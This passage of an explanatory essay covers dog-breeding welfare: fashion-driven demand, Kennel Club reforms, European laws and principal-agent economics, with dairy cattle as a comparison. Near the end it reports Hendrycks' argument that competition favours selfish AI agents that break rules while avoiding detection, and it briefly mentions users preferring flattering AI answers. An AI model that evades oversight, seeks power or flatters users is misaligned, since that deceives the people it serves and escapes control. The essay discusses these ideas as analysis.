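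People copy one another's choice of dog. Sandøe and colleagues cite the psychologist Harold Herzog, who considers such copying a major influence on which breeds become popular, and give the celebrity craze for extra-small Chihuahuas as an example. They also cite Ghirlanda and colleagues (2013), who found no evidence that a breed's behaviour affected its popularity. Packer, Wade and Neufuss found a strong association between social media and owning a flat-faced dog. Pictures online may create demand, or people who already like flat faces may follow accounts that show them. Asking owners about their motives is a poor way to tell which, because few people know, or will admit, that they copied somebody.

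Breeds can also go out of fashion. Pugs made up 41 per cent of the Kennel Club's toy group registrations in 2017 and 14 per cent in 2023. These shares also depend on registrations of other toy breeds, and they leave out unregistered puppies. Even so, a fall that steep suggests demand for a breed can drop quickly while its basic look stays the same.

### Puppies for sale online

Ross and colleagues collected 17,389 British puppy adverts from three websites between June 2018 and May 2020. French bulldogs were the most advertised breed, at 7.4 per cent of adverts. Breeds linked to disorders of body shape made up 3.4 per cent of the 559 breeds and crosses on offer but 47 per cent of the adverts.

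That contrast is less striking than it sounds, because Ross and colleagues took their list of affected breeds from Asher and colleagues' study of the 50 most registered breeds. Rare breeds were excluded however unhealthy they were, so the breeds on the list were bound to be popular.

Adverts for flat-faced breeds fell by 8 per cent between the first year and the second, but adverts overall fell by 12 per cent, so the drop is weak evidence for Ross and colleagues' suggestion that health campaigns may have worked. Prices are better evidence that demand was weakening, since the French bulldog was the only popular breed whose price fell, though a larger supply of puppies would also lower the price.

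The internet makes it harder for buyers to check what they are getting. Animal welfare organisations advise people to see a puppy at home with its mother, but Ross and colleagues describe reports of sellers who rented family homes and presented stand-in mothers. A buyer who listened to a stand-in's breathing would learn nothing about the puppy.

### Crossbreeds without a standard

No kennel club designed the cockapoo, a cross between a cocker spaniel and a poodle, yet it ranked just behind the French bulldog among British dogs under a year old in 2019. Breeders sell many such "designer" crosses for high prices. If clubs and judges were the only cause of bad choices, their buyers should have chosen well.

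Buyers of designer crosses often didn't get what they wanted. Youens and colleagues describe a British survey in which almost half the people who acquired a poodle cross wanted a dog that wouldn't trigger allergies, but researchers have found no difference in allergen levels between homes with supposedly hypoallergenic dogs and homes with other dogs. Buyers also expected the crosses to be healthier than purebreds, but a 2024 study by Bryson and colleagues found that the health of three popular poodle crosses did not differ markedly from that of their parent breeds. Buyers of designer crosses were less likely than buyers of purebreds to see the puppy in person before they got it.

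So buyers can misjudge a dog even when no show judge is involved. But unlike the Bulldog, which became less healthy than its ancestors, the crosses have not become less healthy than their parents. Nobody ranks cockapoos against a breed standard. The crosses are also recent, so it is too early to rule out that fashion alone could push them to an extreme.

### What an informed buyer would choose

Buyers' choices show which of the puppies on sale they preferred, given what they believed at the time, but not what they would have chosen if they had understood the risks or had a healthier alternative. The same problem arises when users prefer flattering answers from an AI system.

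An informed buyer would fairly clearly avoid bad hips and hidden recessive diseases. Nobody wants a lame dog, and a Labrador with good hips looks and behaves like any other Labrador. Buyers of affected dogs suffer from breeders' choices that they could not check by looking at a puppy. They share some responsibility only if the seller told them why testing matters and they still refused to pay a little more for a puppy with tested parents.

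Flat faces are different because buyers can see them and often want them. Some French bulldog owners were put off by their dogs' problems, which suggests that some buyers would choose another breed if they knew what the snoring meant. Others know and buy anyway, so it is wrong to claim that owners in general would never choose these harms. Better information would help the first group, but it wouldn't protect the dogs that the second group buys, because those owners accept a risk that falls mostly on the dog.

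Demand now sustains the flat face, and abolishing dog shows would not end it. But buyers can choose only from what breeders produce. The clubs set the look, closed the registers and taught the public to value purity, so someone who wants a purebred Pug with a moderately long muzzle will find very few.

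## What reforms have achieved

On 19 August 2008, BBC One broadcast *Pedigree Dogs Exposed*, a documentary by the producer Jemima Harrison, to 3.9 million viewers. It featured a Cavalier King Charles spaniel that had won a best in show. The dog had syringomyelia, a disorder in which the skull is too small for the brain and pockets of fluid form in the spinal cord. He had sired eight litters before the diagnosis and sired 26 more after it, although vets advised against breeding from him. The film also reported that the 2003 winner of Crufts, the Kennel Club's main annual show, was a Pekingese that had already had surgery on its soft palate and had to sit on an ice pack for its photograph.

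The Kennel Club replied that the vast majority of breeds were healthy. It complained to Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, which rejected most of the complaint but agreed that the film-makers had not given the club a proper chance to answer some of the allegations. By then, the BBC had asked the club to leave 12 breeds out of the main event at Crufts, the club had refused, and the BBC had stopped covering the show after 42 years. Several sponsors had also left.

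Three inquiries followed. The RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, commissioned a scientific report that appeared in February 2009, and APGAW, the parliamentary group, reported that November. In January 2010 the biologist Patrick Bateson completed a third inquiry, which the Kennel Club helped pay for. All three concluded that breeding practices were harming pedigree dogs. Bateson thought shows could help undo the damage, since they had done so much to change the breeds. He also wanted an independent council on dog breeding, because the club could hardly be "both judge and jury" when it proposed reforms to breeders with strong opinions. The vet Sheila Crispin chaired the new council, but it had little money and could only make recommendations. Most of the reforms in the next few years were therefore the Kennel Club's own.

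### New wording for the standards

In January 2009 the club published revised standards and promised that the standards would not encourage any feature that stopped a dog from breathing, walking or seeing freely. It changed the wording for 78 breeds. The description of the Pug's muzzle, for example, went from "short" to "relatively short". The chairman of the British Bulldog Breed Council complained that the new Bulldog standard would produce "a completely different dog". The RSPCA's chief vet thought the changes were too small to make a real difference.

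No published study seems to have measured the 78 breeds before and after, so the effect of the new wording is unknown, but there are reasons to doubt that it was large. The club had already announced in 1986 that it was removing clauses that called for exaggeration. The French bulldog's standard already asked for well-opened nostrils, which few of the dogs have today. The new wording also works only if judges apply it. Crispin said that no judge should have placed one of the most successful Bulldogs of 2011, but its owner saw nothing wrong with it.

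### Breed Watch and the vet checks

Breed Watch, the club's scheme, tells judges which visible faults to look for. Champdogs' *Visual Health Assessment* describes it as an "early warning system". Most breeds are in Category 1, meaning they have no visible problems linked to their shape. Terrierman's blog post *Watching the Health of Dogs* (2026) lists the Boxer, the Boston Terrier, the Bull Terrier and the Chihuahua among the Category 2 breeds. Category 3 is for the breeds that cause most concern. Judges also report on the health of the dogs they see, and The Dogs Business described plans for a digital form for these reports. The forms could reveal trends, but they depend on judges noticing faults in dogs of a type they may have been rewarding for years.

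The vet checks were a tougher measure. At Crufts in 2012, the best of breed in 15 high-risk breeds had to pass a vet's examination before the judge's decision became final. Six of the 15 dogs failed: the Basset Hound, the Bulldog, the Clumber Spaniel, the Mastiff, the Neapolitan Mastiff and the Pekingese. A specialist judge had just chosen each of the six as the best of its breed at the country's biggest show, yet a vet needed only a brief look to find a visible problem. Angry exhibitors formed a protest group, the Canine Alliance. They had a point that it was unfair to check only some breeds, since unhealthy dogs of any breed can win.

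The checks continue. The Crufts 2026 schedule from the Royal Kennel Club, as the club is now called, lists nine Category 3 breeds, including the Pug, the French Bulldog and five of the six breeds whose winners failed in 2012. The Bloodhound, the Chow Chow and the Chinese Crested were among the original 15 and are now in Category 2. Their health may have improved, but the club itself decides each breed's category, so the shorter list is weak evidence of improvement.

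The checks also do little to control breeding. A dog that fails loses its award and cannot go on to the next round, but its owner can still use it at stud. The vet looks only for problems visible on the day, and would probably have passed the Cavalier in the film because its disorder takes an MRI scan to confirm.

### Breathing grades at Crufts

The Respiratory Function Grading Scheme, which grades a dog's breathing before and after exercise, gives show organisers better information than a judge can get by looking. The Kennel Club's *Crufts to introduce health entry requirement for popular brachycephalic breeds from 2025* announced that Pugs, Bulldogs and French Bulldogs would need a valid grade to compete, with a new test every two years, and that dogs in Grade 3, the worst, would be excluded. According to The Kennel Club's *Kennel Club updates RFG Scheme Crufts entry criteria*, from 2026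 the club also excluded dogs in Grade 2 and required foreign exhibitors to have their dogs graded before entering. If show dogs resemble the volunteers in Ilska and colleagues' study, the stricter rule excludes between a sixth and a fifth of them.

Such a rule can miss risks to a dog's puppies, as a French bulldog that won its breed at Crufts in 2024 shows. Vets and campaigners criticised the award because the dog's nostrils looked almost closed, and the Kennel Club's defenders pointed out that it had a breathing grade of 0. Both sides may have been right about the dog, since nearly a third of the dogs with badly narrowed nostrils in Liu and colleagues' study had no clinical disease. But the grade doesn't settle whether the dog was a good choice for breeding. Particle News' *Genetic study on flat faced dogs prompts new Kennel Club breeding guidance* puts the heritability of nostril size at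 between 31 and 39 per cent, so the dog's puppies would tend to have narrower nostrils than average, and some might not breathe as well as their father. The judge also chose the dog even though it lacked the open nostrils the standard asks for.

It is too early to tell whether the Crufts rule has improved breathing, because the first winners under it competed in March 2025 and their oldest puppies are barely adult. The rule also directly affects few French bulldogs, because few now come from recent show winners. More Bulldogs do, so the rule could help that breed more. The club now marks any mating that involves a Grade 2 dog as "not recommended", according to Particle News. Breeders who never show their dogs can ignore this advice as well as the Crufts rule.

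In February 2026 the club opened the scheme to the 14 other breeds that Tomlinson and colleagues had tested. *Kennel Club Quietly Adds 14 Breeds to High Risk List* (Kanowski, 2026) reports that breeders dominated the comments under the announcement and said the club was targeting them unfairly. Some suspected that it wanted the fees, although it offered free tests at Crufts that year. Dogs Australia's *Updated list of breeds that can be assessed under the RFG scheme* (2026) puts only two of the added breeds, the Pekingese and the Japanese Chin, at high risk, alongside the original three. A breed can be on the list without having much disease. The Maltese is included, although it had almost no breathing noise in Tomlinson and colleagues' tests.

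### Looking at the whole dog

A breathing test cannot detect a bent spine or an ulcerated eye. In November 2025 APGAW launched a checklist of ten visible features, for use by breeders, buyers and the council officers who license breeders. BSAVA's *New Innate Health Tool available to assess dog's suitability to breed* (2025) explains that the checklist covers the most common and serious extremes of body shape.

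The Royal Kennel Club also accepted, in a review of its own work, that extreme conformation was still among its biggest welfare problems, according to Licensed Breeder's *The RKC Impact Review*. The review described "conformational creep", in which harm builds up before a dog looks obviously extreme. It led to a Veterinary Conformation Assessment, which a vet carries out before a dog is bred. The assessment covers 11 traits, applies to every breed, and costs £10 plus the vet's fee, according to ShootingUK's *Royal Kennel Club conformation assessment* (2 December 2026).

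The assessment has a vet examine dogs before they are mated, as APGAW had asked in 2009, and it can reach dogs that never go to a show. It is not known how many breeders will pay for it, and those who do may not act on the results. Under the hip scheme, many breeders had their dogs' hips scored and then did little with the scores.

### Inbreeding and popular sires

From March 2009 the Kennel Club banned matings between parent and child and between brother and sister. Bateson wanted it to ban matings between grandparents and grandchildren too. Such bans prevent the worst new inbreeding but do not remove the inbreeding that has built up over a century of matings between more distant relatives.

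The 2015 study that found popular sires in virtually every British breed also found that inbreeding rose fastest in the 1980s and 1990s and more slowly afterwards, and that a few breeds had regained a little diversity. But the improvement began after 2000, several years before the film and the ban, and imported dogs probably explain part of it.

Sweden's kennel club went further and set a maximum level of inbreeding. According to Harrison's 2012 follow-up film, no Boxer born there in the previous two years had an inbreeding coefficient above 6.25 per cent, the figure for the puppies of first cousins. Swedish breed clubs also limited how often breeders could use the same sire.

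Britain had no such limits. The same film reported that the geneticist Bruce Cattanach, a Boxer breeder himself, had found more than 30 cases of an often fatal kidney disease in young Boxers. One champion, who had sired 894 puppies, was the father or grandfather in almost half of the cases. Nobody had proved that he carried a faulty gene, but if he did, it was already widespread. The Royal Kennel Club now plans to make it easier to see how often breeders use each sire. According to Licensed Breeder, it will consider further rules only if educating breeders doesn't work.

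### The Dutch muzzle rule

A kennel club can only refuse to register a puppy or refuse to admit a dog to a show, whereas a law can also bind breeders who don't belong to a club. Dutch law already banned breeding that harms the parents or their offspring, and in 2019 the government set out how it would enforce the ban for short-faced dogs. Breeders may not use a dog whose muzzle is less than about 0.3 times the length of its skull, and dogs with ratios between 0.3 and 0.5 must meet further conditions. The Dutch Kennel Club then stopped issuing ordinary pedigrees in twelve breeds for puppies whose parents didn't meet these criteria. The muzzle rule restricts breeding, not ownership, although Kanowski writes that it is illegal even to own a dog of these breeds in the Netherlands.

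For some breeds the minimum amounts to a ban on pure breeding. The longest-faced Pug that Packer and colleagues measured had a ratio of 0.21, so a Dutch Pug breeder who follows the rule has to cross the breed with another. The aim is defensible, since the risk of blocked airways falls steeply between a Pug's muzzle length and an ordinary one. The rule is less fair to individual dogs, because it excludes a King Charles spaniel that breathes silently but allows a longer-faced dog that breathes noisily. Whether a dog passes also depends on how vets measure its muzzle, as the conflicting figures for Boxers showed.

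There is no good evidence on the rule's effects. A fall in pedigree registrations would not show that fewer flat-faced puppies were being born, because breeders could sell puppies without pedigrees and buyers could get them from abroad. To measure the effects, researchers would have to grade the breathing of young dogs in the Netherlands, including imported ones, and compare it with that of dogs born before 2019.

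### Norway's courts

In Norway, an animal protection society sued the national kennel club, breed clubs and several breeders, arguing that breeding Bulldogs and Cavaliers broke the Animal Welfare Act. A court in Oslo agreed in 2022. The appeal court reversed the decision on Bulldogs but upheld the one on Cavaliers, and in 2023 the Supreme Court confirmed that the way the defendants bred Cavaliers was unlawful. The ruling still allowed a serious programme of crossing Cavaliers with other breeds.

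Cavaliers' poor health helps explain why their breeders had the weaker case. Experts in the British films said that about half of Cavaliers have a heart murmur by age five and that up to 70 per cent have syringomyelia by age six. Because both disorders are so common, a breeder who uses only healthy Cavaliers has few to choose from, and breeding from so few would make the breed more inbred. Bulldog breeders could at least argue that they had a breathing test and that their dogs varied enough for it to be useful.

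The judgment applies only to particular breeders and clubs, so people in Norway can still keep Cavaliers and buy them in Sweden. It is not yet clear whether the judgment has led to healthier dogs, and it will be hard to tell without following the puppies for years, since both disorders become more common with age.

### The European Union

The EU has adopted its first law on the welfare of dogs and cats. Parliament passed it on 28 April by 558 votes to 35 (European Parliament, *Welfare of dogs and cats and their traceability*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 22 May, with only the Czech Republic abstaining (Agence Europe, *EU Council adopts new regulation on welfare of cats and dogs*, 2026). The text is dated 17 June.

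Several of its rules affect the choice of parents:

- Nobody may breed dogs to produce excessive traits that pose significant risks to health.
- Matings between parents and offspring, grandparents and grandchildren, siblings or half-siblings are illegal.
- Dogs with excessive traits may not take part in shows.
- A female that has had two caesareans may not have further litters, according to EUbusiness. This would matter a great deal to Bulldog breeders, who often rely on the operation.

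The ban on showing extreme dogs could change what judges reward more than any rewording of a standard has, but its effect depends on what counts as "excessive". Similarly, bulldog standards have long let judges decide what looks deformed. EBCD's *The new EU rules on the welfare and traceability of dogs* (2026) explains that the EU has asked its food safety authority, EFSA, to evaluate extreme traits in 2026. Inspectors could enforce a measured limit much more easily than a general description.

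The new EU rules cannot have improved any dog's health yet, because none of them apply. Gavinelli (2026), who heads the European Commission's animal welfare unit, writes in *The new EU rules on the welfare and traceability of dogs* that the first rules start two years after the law enters into force, which will be no earlier than the summer of 2028. Others start after three, five or ten years. In *EU Adopts New Rules on Dog and Cat Welfare and Traceability*, British animal lawyers at A-LAW welcome the law but expect its impact to remain unclear for some time. Member states may keep stricter rules, so the Dutch need not relax theirs. England is outside the EU, but since 2018 its licensing rules have barred licensed breeders from breeding from a dog whose shape or genes are likely to harm its puppies.

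### PETA against the American Kennel Club

In 2025 the animal rights group PETA complained to the American Kennel Club about breed standards that it said made dogs ill, and paid the $3,750 in deposits that the club's procedure required. That July it asked a New York court to stop the club from using its standards for the Bulldog, French Bulldog, Pug, Dachshund and Shar Pei.

The court dismissed the case on 6 April 2026 without considering the dogs' health. PETA had used a procedure meant mainly for challenging government bodies. Cohen (2026), in *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, Inc. v American Kennel Club*, explained that the procedure can apply to a private organisation only if the person suing is subject to its authority, such as a union member or a tenant in a co-operative building. PETA was not a member of the club or under its control. PETA's lawyers were considering their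 options, according to AP's *Judge tosses PETA's lawsuit against the American Kennel Club* (2026).

After the ruling, dog owners have little chance of using the same procedure. The club's members are other clubs, so an owner who pays for a Pug's airway surgery is usually an outsider, as PETA was. The people who chose a standard are best placed to challenge it this way. Owners may still have other claims, such as one against the breeder who sold them the dog.

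### Crossing with other breeds

When every dog in a breed has the same harmful gene, or nearly every dog has a very short face, breeders have to bring in dogs from outside the breed. Bateson said the club should not rule this out to protect "artificial boundaries around breeds". The Dalmatian's cross with a pointer remains the clearest success, because it dealt with one known gene and anyone can check the result by testing the descendants' urine.

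Cattanach showed in the 1990s that crossing with another breed need not change a breed's look for long. He mated a Boxer to a corgi to get a naturally short tail, because vets were giving up cosmetic tail docking. He then mated the descendants to Boxers. Within a few generations they looked like ordinary Boxers with short tails, and the Kennel Club registered them.

A flat face is a harder problem, because breeders cannot restore the old look without bringing back the short skull, so some have given up the look. German breeders crossed Pugs with small terriers to produce the retropug. Swiss breeders crossed Bulldogs with a longer-legged type, and the national kennel club recognised the result as a new breed, the Continental Bulldog. These crosses give buyers a choice they would otherwise lack, but they do nothing for dogs in the old register, whose breeders can carry on as before. Owners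 and breeders often describe the crosses as healthier, which is plausible for breathing, but large studies that graded them alongside their parent breeds would be much better evidence.

The Lundehund, a Norwegian puffin-hunting breed, came close to extinction and often suffers from gut disease. With their kennel club's approval, Norwegian breeders have crossed it with other Nordic breeds. As expected, the crosses have more genetic diversity. A fall in gut disease would be a better measure of success, but it will take longer to establish.

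Resistance to reform comes mainly from breed clubs. When a breeder wanted to bring one of the pointer-descended Dalmatians to Britain, the British Dalmatian Club called the plan "irresponsible". The Kennel Club used its power as the national club to overrule the breed club and register the dog, which later appeared at Crufts.

### The kennel clubs' case

Kennel clubs have paid for much of the research their critics rely on. The American club says it has given more than $40 million to its canine health charity since 1995, according to AP. After the 2008 film, the British club committed £1.2 million to a centre for developing genetic tests and built an online tool that predicts how inbred the puppies of a planned mating would be. It also helped develop the breathing test. The voluntary scheme it runs with vets probably contributed to the slow decline in bad hips, the best-documented improvement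 in pedigree dogs' health.

Clubs also argue that they can influence only those breeders who stay with them. In 2008 the president of the British Veterinary Association agreed, saying that a club that lost most of its supporters "would cease to have any influence". But members who know that a club fears losing them can delay reform by threatening to leave. Outside pressure seems to have influenced the British club more than persuasion has. Its chairman, Ian Seath, warned breeders that without the new health plan "external factors could pose a real risk to some of our most loved breeds" (Royal Kennel Club, 2026).

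The clubs' most serious argument is that strict rules will drive buyers to sellers who do no health tests. Unregistered breeders already supply most British puppies, so a breeder whom the Kennel Club turns away can go on selling to the same buyers. But unregistered breeders also met much of the demand during the French bulldog boom, when the club's rules were mild, so lenient rules did not keep buyers with registered breeders either. *The shape of suffering*, a report for the RSPCA (Brown, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), describes extreme body shapes in pets as a growing problem, eighteen years after the film *Pedigree Dogs Exposed*.

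The argument is stronger against a club that acts alone than against a law. The EU's rules will cover unregistered breeders too, and puppies imported for sale will have to meet equivalent standards. The rules will still be hard to enforce on small breeders. Only breeders who produce more than five litters a year or keep more than five breeding females will need official approval before they sell puppies, so many people will sell litters from home without an inspector visiting first.

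## When an intermediary's choices harm the end user

Most reforms of dog breeding have tried to change what judges reward or to forbid certain matings. These reforms don't explain why people who are fond of dogs kept choosing unhealthy ones, or whether other intermediaries are likely to make the same mistake. Economists have studied the problem in schools and repair shops, and livestock breeders have studied it in cattle.

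### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one person, the principal, depends on the work of another, the agent, who has different interests and is hard to supervise. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that paying the agent for results can backfire when a job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

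Suppose the principal can measure task 1 but has no way of measuring task 2. In the model, a bonus for task 1 is worth paying only if:

B1 > B2 × C12 ÷ C22

- B1 and B2 are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task.
- C12 is how much harder the agent finds extra effort on one task after doing more of the other.
- C22 is how quickly extra effort on task 2 gets harder as the agent does more of it.

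If B1 is 1, B2 is 3 and C12 is half of C22, the right-hand side is 1.5, so a bonus for test scores would do more harm than good. If teaching one skill made the other easier to teach, C12 would be negative and the bonus would improve both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a job that is worthless without the unmeasured task, where time spent on one task leaves less for the other. They prove that the best contract then pays a fixed wage, because any bonus would draw all the agent's effort to the measured task. The proof assumes that agents will do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for dog breeders, since many of them breed as a hobby.

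Show prizes reward breeders for a dog's looks, so by this reasoning breeders might produce healthier dogs if nobody gave prizes. But the principal in the model sets the agent's pay and suffers if the pay is badly designed, whereas the future owners of a show dog's puppies have no say in the prizes.

Ownership also matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe fast-food chains in which franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant to push up sales loses income later, so the chain can safely offer a strong incentive. Similarly, a dairy farmer who keeps the cows he breeds has to live with the results of his choices, but a dog breeder who sells most of each litter as puppies mostly does not.

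### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical patterns tended to break down when governments tried to use them to control the economy.

Dairy breeders had a similar problem when they favoured "dairy type", meaning lean, angular cows that looked like heavy milkers. Butler and Moore (2018), in *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, point out that angularity is the opposite of good body condition, which is important for health and fertility. They think selection for angularity probably contributed directly to falling fertility. Angularity may once have been a fair guide to how much of its food a cow turned into milk, but breeders who selected for it also got thin cows.

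Goodhart's law describes the Pug's case less well. Judges left health out of their ranking, and nobody ever used a flat face as a measure of health, so there was no reliable measure to undermine.

### Selecting on two traits

The breeder's equation covers one trait. For several traits at once, geneticists use:

change = Gβ

Here β lists the weights the selector gives to the traits, and G is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. A trait's genetic variance measures how much inherited variation there is to select on. A negative covariance between two traits means that genes that improve one tend to worsen the other.

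Take an invented breed with two traits, looks and health, and G = [[0.6, −0.2], [−0.2, 0.3]]. Multiplying out gives the change in one generation:

- change in looks = 0.6 × (weight on looks) − 0.2 × (weight on health)
- change in health = −0.2 × (weight on looks) + 0.3 × (weight on health)

Suppose the owner cares a little about looks and a lot about health, so that the owner's gain is 0.2 times the change in looks plus 0.8 times the change in health.

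| Selector's weights (looks, health) | Change in looks | Change in health | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.040 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.36 | −0.05 | 0.032 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.152 |

A judge who looks only at appearance leaves the owner slightly worse off. If health gets 30 per cent of the weight, the owner gains because the better looks more than make up for the loss of health, but the dog's health still falls. The owner breaks even when health gets about 17 per cent of the weight, while the dog's health stops falling only at 40 per cent or more. Between those two figures, owners are more satisfied with each generation of dogs while the dogs get sicker. Owners who set the weights by their own values would do better for the dog, but only because these owners care so much about health. Some real owners of flat-faced dogs would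 give it less weight.

The 40 per cent threshold depends on the covariance. If the covariance were −0.1, the threshold would fall to 25 per cent. If it were zero, selection that ignored health would leave health unchanged, and giving health any weight would improve it. Nobody can work out the real threshold for Pugs yet, because the genetic correlation between muzzle length and breathing is unknown.

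### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Buyers can normally correct a bad selector by taking their money elsewhere, but only if they find out that the product is bad. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence goods" for things whose quality buyers cannot fully judge even after paying for them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives repairs, medical treatment and software as examples. A car may run well after a repair, but the driver still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

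Dogs are partly credence goods, meaning goods whose quality buyers can't fully judge even after purchase. Many owners think noisy breathing is normal and can't tell whether a limp is inherited or comes from how the dog was raised. Even an owner who recognizes a problem and its cause may not buy another dog for ten years, and few people would want to exchange the one they have.

### Four conditions for harm

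Taken together, these arguments suggest that an intermediary is likely to harm end users when:

- **The selector does not bear the cost.** Someone who loses nothing by a bad choice has little reason to change the weights.
- **The selector judges a visible proxy.** The harm is greatest when the proxy conflicts with something users need, as looks conflict with health in the invented breed.
- **The selector ranks candidates against each other.** Producers then gain by going further than their rivals, even when the product was already good enough.
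- **Users cannot detect the harm or go elsewhere.** Otherwise they would stop buying, and producers would have to respond.

Show breeding of flat-faced dogs largely meets all four conditions, though breeders bear some of the harm and some owners do notice it. The list was based on dogs, so they are weak support for it, and dairy cattle are a fairer test.

### Milk and fertility

American Holsteins gave 6,309 kilograms of milk a year in 1964 and 11,324 in 2004, according to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*. By 2004 they also took about 30 days longer to conceive. Changes in feeding or housing could have caused both changes, but the University of Minnesota had kept two groups of Holsteins under the same management since 1964, selecting one for milk and leaving the other unselected. The unselected cows' milk yield and fertility stayed the same, while the selected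 cows followed the national trend in both. No study of dogs isolates the effect of selection so well.

The evidence on udder health is weaker. VanRaden's *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit* (2004) reports that American Holsteins' inherited tendency to have high cell counts in their milk, a sign of udder infection, barely rose in the 1990s.

Breeders rank bulls with an index, a weighted sum of each bull's genetic merit for different traits. The first index from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), in 1971, gave 52 per cent of the weight to milk and 48 per cent to fat. It gave none to fertility, although *Reproductive performance of Norwegian cattle from 1985 to 2005* puts the average genetic correlation between fertility and production at about 0.3 in the unfavourable direction. VanRaden thinks cattle shows "may do more harm than good", because they ignore costs that farmers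 can measure. Young breeders learned at judging contests to prefer bigger cows, though a big cow's extra feed costs more than her extra beef is worth.

Dairy breeding therefore ranked bulls on an incomplete measure of what farmers needed. But farmers chose which bulls to use and paid for the cows that failed to conceive. Fertility still fell for forty years, so bearing the cost did not protect farmers.

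One reason is that people in the industry misunderstood the cause. Butler and Moore say they expected better management to make up for any genetic decline. Another is that farmers had no figures to act on. They could see that a cow wasn't pregnant, but not which bulls tended to have infertile daughters. VanRaden notes that nobody in the United States was evaluating bulls for their daughters' fertility in 1990.

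Norway had better records. Since 1975 it has registered every veterinary treatment for each cow, according to *Growth rate, health and welfare in a dairy herd with natural suckling*. Breeders of the Norwegian Red added fertility to their goals in the early 1970s and health later that decade (*Level-biases in estimated breeding values*). Butler and Moore report that the breed's fertility stayed fairly constant from 1985 to 2005, while fertility fell in much of the world. The comparison is imperfect because the Norwegian Red is a different breed kept in different conditions. But farmers everywhere lost money on infertile cows, so those losses can't explain the difference.

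### Whether paying for sick cows led to the correction

The American index gained cell count and length of productive life in 1994, then fertility and ease of calving in 2003. In Ireland, the share of cows that calved after their first insemination fell from 55 per cent in 1990 to 44 per cent in 2001, the year the country introduced a broader index. Fertility later made up 35 per cent of that index. Butler and Moore report that the average interval between calvings grew by 1.25 days a year in the 1990s, and that since the mid-2000s it has levelled off or shortened in many countries.

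Farmers' costs probably help to explain this. Dairy farmers had paid for poor fertility for decades without the right measurements to select against it. Once they could see which bulls had fertile daughters, they had a financial reason to choose them. Dog breeders had hip scores but little reason to use them, and progress was slower than where breeders had both the measurements and the reason.

Costs also determine how far the correction goes. USDA (2026) weights each trait in the current index by its effect on the herd's profit and gives animal welfare no monetary value. It counts a case of mastitis, a painful udder infection, as a $98 loss and a case of milk fever as a $44 loss. A very painful disease that is cheap to treat will get little weight.

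Fertility shows what can happen when a trait is given too little weight. The table gives the weight on daughter pregnancy rate, which measures how quickly a bull's daughters conceive, and the change in the breed's genetic merit for that trait over a decade.

| | Weight in the index | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | None | −1.0 points (actual) |
| 2003 index | 7% | +1.0 points (forecast) |
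| 2025 index | 3% | −0.2 points (forecast) |

USDA expects this trait to decline slightly under the 2025 index despite its positive weight, as health does in the invented breed at 30 per cent. Cows should take less than one extra day to conceive, while two other fertility measures and resistance to all six diseases in the index should improve. Farmers' and cows' interests mostly coincide here, but the index protects cows' health only to the extent that it is profitable.

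USDA's separate index for grazing herds supports this explanation. Farmers who rely on grass need their cows to calve in the same season, so infertility costs them more. Their index values daughter pregnancy rate at $17.30 a point instead of $6, and cows that rank high on it are slightly more fertile than average instead of slightly less.

The correction has not made udder infections rare. *Improving udder health in crossbred cows in New Zealand* cites an incidence of about 11 per cent per lactation and a national cost of NZ$180 million a year.

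### When intermediaries help

Farmers could not have corrected the decline by getting rid of intermediaries. The heritability of mastitis is only about 0.04, according to *Genetics of animal health and disease in cattle*, so one cow's record reveals almost nothing about her father's genes. Geneticists can estimate how reliable a bull's evaluation is from the number of daughters with records, n:

reliability = n ÷ (n + (4 − h²) ÷ h²)

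With a heritability (h²) of 0.04, the reliability becomes n ÷ (n + 99), where n is the number of a bull's daughters with records. A farmer with ten daughters gets a reliability of 9 per cent, while somebody who collects records on a thousand from many farms gets 91 per cent. Experiments in Norway have shown that breeders can reduce susceptibility to mastitis despite its low heritability, but they need someone to pool the records.

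Pet buyers need an honest expert's help even more than farmers do, because they can't check a dog's hips and airways themselves. But show judges mostly assess a dog's appearance, which buyers can already see.

Expertise alone doesn't make an intermediary trustworthy, since a mechanic who knows which repair a car needs also knows which unnecessary ones the driver won't question. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, examined when markets deter such fraud. According to *The information paradox in a monopolist’s credence goods market* (2021), one of their results is that even an expert with no competitors will serve customers honestly if the customers can hold the expert liable for doing too little. American puppy lemon laws put some of that liability on sellers, but they don't cover the judge who made the puppy's father a champion.

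## Is animal breeding a good model for AI?

Breeders change dogs and cows by deciding which animals become parents. AI models have no parents in that sense, and engineers can alter a model without waiting for the next generation. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued about how far the comparison holds. Most asked whether AI systems will come to seek power for themselves. The evidence from dogs is mainly relevant to a more ordinary question, whether AI systems will serve the people who use them.

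### Natural selection outside biology

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition among companies and armed forces will subject AI systems to natural selection, and that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. Selfish behaviour here means anything that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. If one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only not to get caught, the rival's agent has more options. It will therefore probably make more money, and other companies will copy it.

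The argument rests on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Natural selection takes place in any population where:

- individuals differ from one another (variation);
- later individuals resemble the earlier ones they came from (heredity);
- some variants spread more than others (differential fitness).

None of these conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks thinks AI easily meets all three. There are many models, and they differ. Developers base new models on old ones, and even when they train one from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. Companies and users adopt some models and drop others.

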